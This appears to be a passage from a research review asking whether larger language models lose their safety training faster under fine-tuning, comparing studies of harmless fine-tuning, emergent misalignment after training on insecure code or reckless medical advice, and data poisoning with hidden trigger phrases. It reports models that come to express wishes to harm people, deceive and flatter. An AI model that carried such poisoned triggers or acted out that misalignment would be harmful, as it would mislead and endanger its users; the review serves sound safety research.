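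To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they started out equally safe and even when the later training consisted of ordinary instructions. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in how well they keep their safety training if developers used different data for it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safety also lasted better when the safety data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data.

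Rebound also occurred in the other direction. Models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless answers. But they relearned the harmful behaviour faster than they had first learned it, so a model that passes a safety test may still be affected by earlier training. Huang and colleagues used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters from three different families, so their results can't show whether size influences these effects.

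### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data is the most common case in practice. It is also the cleanest test of whether a model keeps its safety training, because the new data contains no unsafe behaviour to learn. Few studies compare model sizes in this setting.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of everyday instructions with all safety questions removed. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models comply much more often.

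The results varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the small Llama model complied with 73 per cent of the requests in one run and 82 per cent in another. Researchers who ran each model only once could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of scale. The two models also come from different families, so comparing them would provide little evidence about the effect of size even without this variation.

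Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the same questions, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training on answers written by people. The fine-tuning method was the same, so the damage seems to come mostly from what is new to the model in the data.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds that when models lose their safeguards, including through harmless fine-tuning, larger models lose less answer quality but show a wider gap in safety between the original and altered versions. Part of that wider gap comes from knowledge, because a larger model that complies with a dangerous request can give a more accurate answer. It may therefore become more dangerous than a small model even if both comply equally often. The safety gap is the right comparison for judging the risk of misuse, but a wider gap isn't evidence that the larger model's refusals were more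 fragile.

### Emergent misalignment in very large models

The strongest evidence that safety training is more fragile in larger models comes from emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour to topics unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to express a wish to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

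They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the secure copy's score minus the insecure copy's, so a higher number means more emergent misalignment.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
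|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
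| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | no result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o, which has about 200 billion parameters by an outside estimate, had a difference of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant effect in both runs.

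Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation depends on the models above 200 billion parameters and could reflect differences between model families. Models of the same size also differed greatly. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 3.74, about twice its base version's average. Llama-3.1-70B showed more misalignment on average than the larger Qwen3-235B. The DeepSeek and large Qwen models are mixture-of-experts models, counted here by their total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, so ranking models by that number would put the 70-billion-parameter Llama models above it.

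The apparent threshold also depends on the behaviour being measured. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, insecure-code training caused significant damage in 13 of the model runs, compared with 7 on the alignment test. The affected models included both 8-billion-parameter Llamas.

### Stopping before the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They saved copies of the model during the roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last copy in each run that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, these copies had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90 per cent in five of the seven. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task in one run and all of it in the other, with no significant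 misalignment in either.

This suggests a reason why the largest models might look worst. If a large model learns the task in 8 steps and then trains for another 32, it gets much more surplus training than a small model that needs most of the 40 steps. This is a guess, because the published results don't show how quickly the unaffected models learned. Copies without statistically significant misalignment could also have had a small amount that went undetected.

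For GPT-4o, whose intermediate copies weren't available, the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default. The model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the task, and the misalignment gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56.

Early stopping worked much less well for medical data. All 12 models tested became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and none could learn 90 per cent of the task without doing so. The correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. But the alignment test includes questions about human safety and harm, which overlap with the training data, so larger models may have scored worse partly because they had learned the task better.

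*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises a further doubt, because it tested different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss. The two results may be compatible, because a model's training loss can keep falling after its skill at the task has stopped improving. In that case, stopping early would leave the training loss higher but sacrifice little skill.

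### A benchmark with no clear size trend

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and, for each behaviour, calculated

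shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 55 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The next table shows the average shift across behaviours and datasets. It also shows the changes in how often the models gave coherent answers and in their scores on three ability tests.

| Model | Parameters | Misalignment shift | Coherent answers | Ability tests |
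|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 | −16.7 points | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 | −14.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 | −12.9 points | +0.6 points |
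| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 points | −1.7 points |

Differences in model size explain much of the apparent conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein. EMERGE includes no model above 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found no consistent misalignment from insecure code below that size. They cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models were, if anything, less misaligned. A sharp increase in misalignment above 200 billion parameters would be compatible with all these results.

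The results also depend on the training data. Llama 3.3 70B showed no reliable misalignment after training on insecure code, but it had the second-largest shift in EMERGE, where most of the datasets covered other subjects. EMERGE also leaves out test questions from the same field as the training data, which removes an overlap that may have strengthened the size trend for medical advice.

Loss of ability is a less convincing explanation. It may have inflated the result for Ministral 3, which had the largest shift and lost the most ability, but the remaining models show no trend either. Qwen3.8 27B barely shifted, possibly because Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which left an important part of most of this model's layers unchanged.

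The two families with more than one size in the table give the fairest comparison. The misalignment shift was almost the same across the Gemma 3 models and slightly smaller in the larger Qwen3 model than in the smaller one. In both families, though, the larger model's answers stayed coherent more often. Larger size may have protected general ability but done little to protect safety. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, with the same learning rate at every size, so small differences could be due to chance or to a rate that suited one size better.

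### Learning harmful patterns from few examples

Related studies of data poisoning measure how easily a model picks up bad behaviour from a few harmful examples hidden among ordinary ones. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found that larger models were easier to influence in their first test. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the errors the poisoning was meant to cause as a 770-million-parameter one. In a second test, where the poisoning was meant to degrade the models' answers more generally, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

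*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison of 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, at most 2 per cent of them harmful. The harmful examples contained answers to dangerous requests, political bias, or code that became insecure in a particular year. They then scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning.

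Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. After five passes through the data, the score for dangerous requests rose by 0.063 for each unit of log model size, or about 0.15 for a tenfold increase in size if the logarithm is natural. The trend was also significant for political bias, but not for insecure code. Every model was trained at the same learning rate, which may have affected the larger ones more.

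Gemma 2 was an exception, since its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest this could be because of how its developers trained it or because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

In a newer study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were neither easier nor harder to poison. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The training text included documents intended to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

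Many people had expected larger models to be safer because their larger training sets would dilute any harmful text. The result contradicts that but doesn't rule out a modest effect of size. Souly and colleagues tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so one model could have needed up to two and a half times as many as another without the experiment showing it. They also studied pre-training, whereas Bowen and colleagues studied models that already had safety training. When Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning, the number of harmful examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, but the main fine-tuning tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model.

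### Faster learning as a common cause

Larger models usually learn more from each example. That would make them better at new skills, and also quicker to pick up harmful behaviour, without making their safety training any weaker. Suppose the share of a lesson that a model has learned after n examples is

share learned = 1 − e^(−n/c)

where c is smaller for faster learners. With c = 50 for a large model and c = 200 for a small one, 50 examples teach the large model 63 per cent of the lesson and the small one 22 per cent. If the lesson is a useful skill, the large model looks more capable. If the lesson is to comply with dangerous requests, it looks less safe. But the small model would reach the same 63 per cent after 200 examples, and the two might then be equally unsafe.

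Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may show this trend because they learn faster or because their safety training is easier to remove. They propose checking whether size has a stronger effect on learning harmful material than on learning harmless material. If the effect is equally strong for both, faster learning could explain the trend without larger models' safety training being especially fragile.

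Faster learning is consistent with several of the other results. It could cause the steeper initial fall in Ji and colleagues' larger models, and it would mean that large models in Schreiber and Goldstein's fixed-length runs kept training further past the point where they had learned the task. It may also matter when the data is harmless. Fraser and colleagues found that a model lost little safety when it trained on its own answers, from which it had little to learn, so safety loss may depend on how much a model learns as well as on whether the data is harmful.

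Faster learning can't be the only factor, however. Larger Gemma 2 models weren't more vulnerable to poisoning, and the larger Qwen3 model didn't have a bigger misalignment shift than the smaller one. The quality and variety of the safety training may matter more than learning speed in these cases. As with other kinds of forgetting, a fair comparison would have to measure the loss of safety in models that had learned the same amount from the new data.
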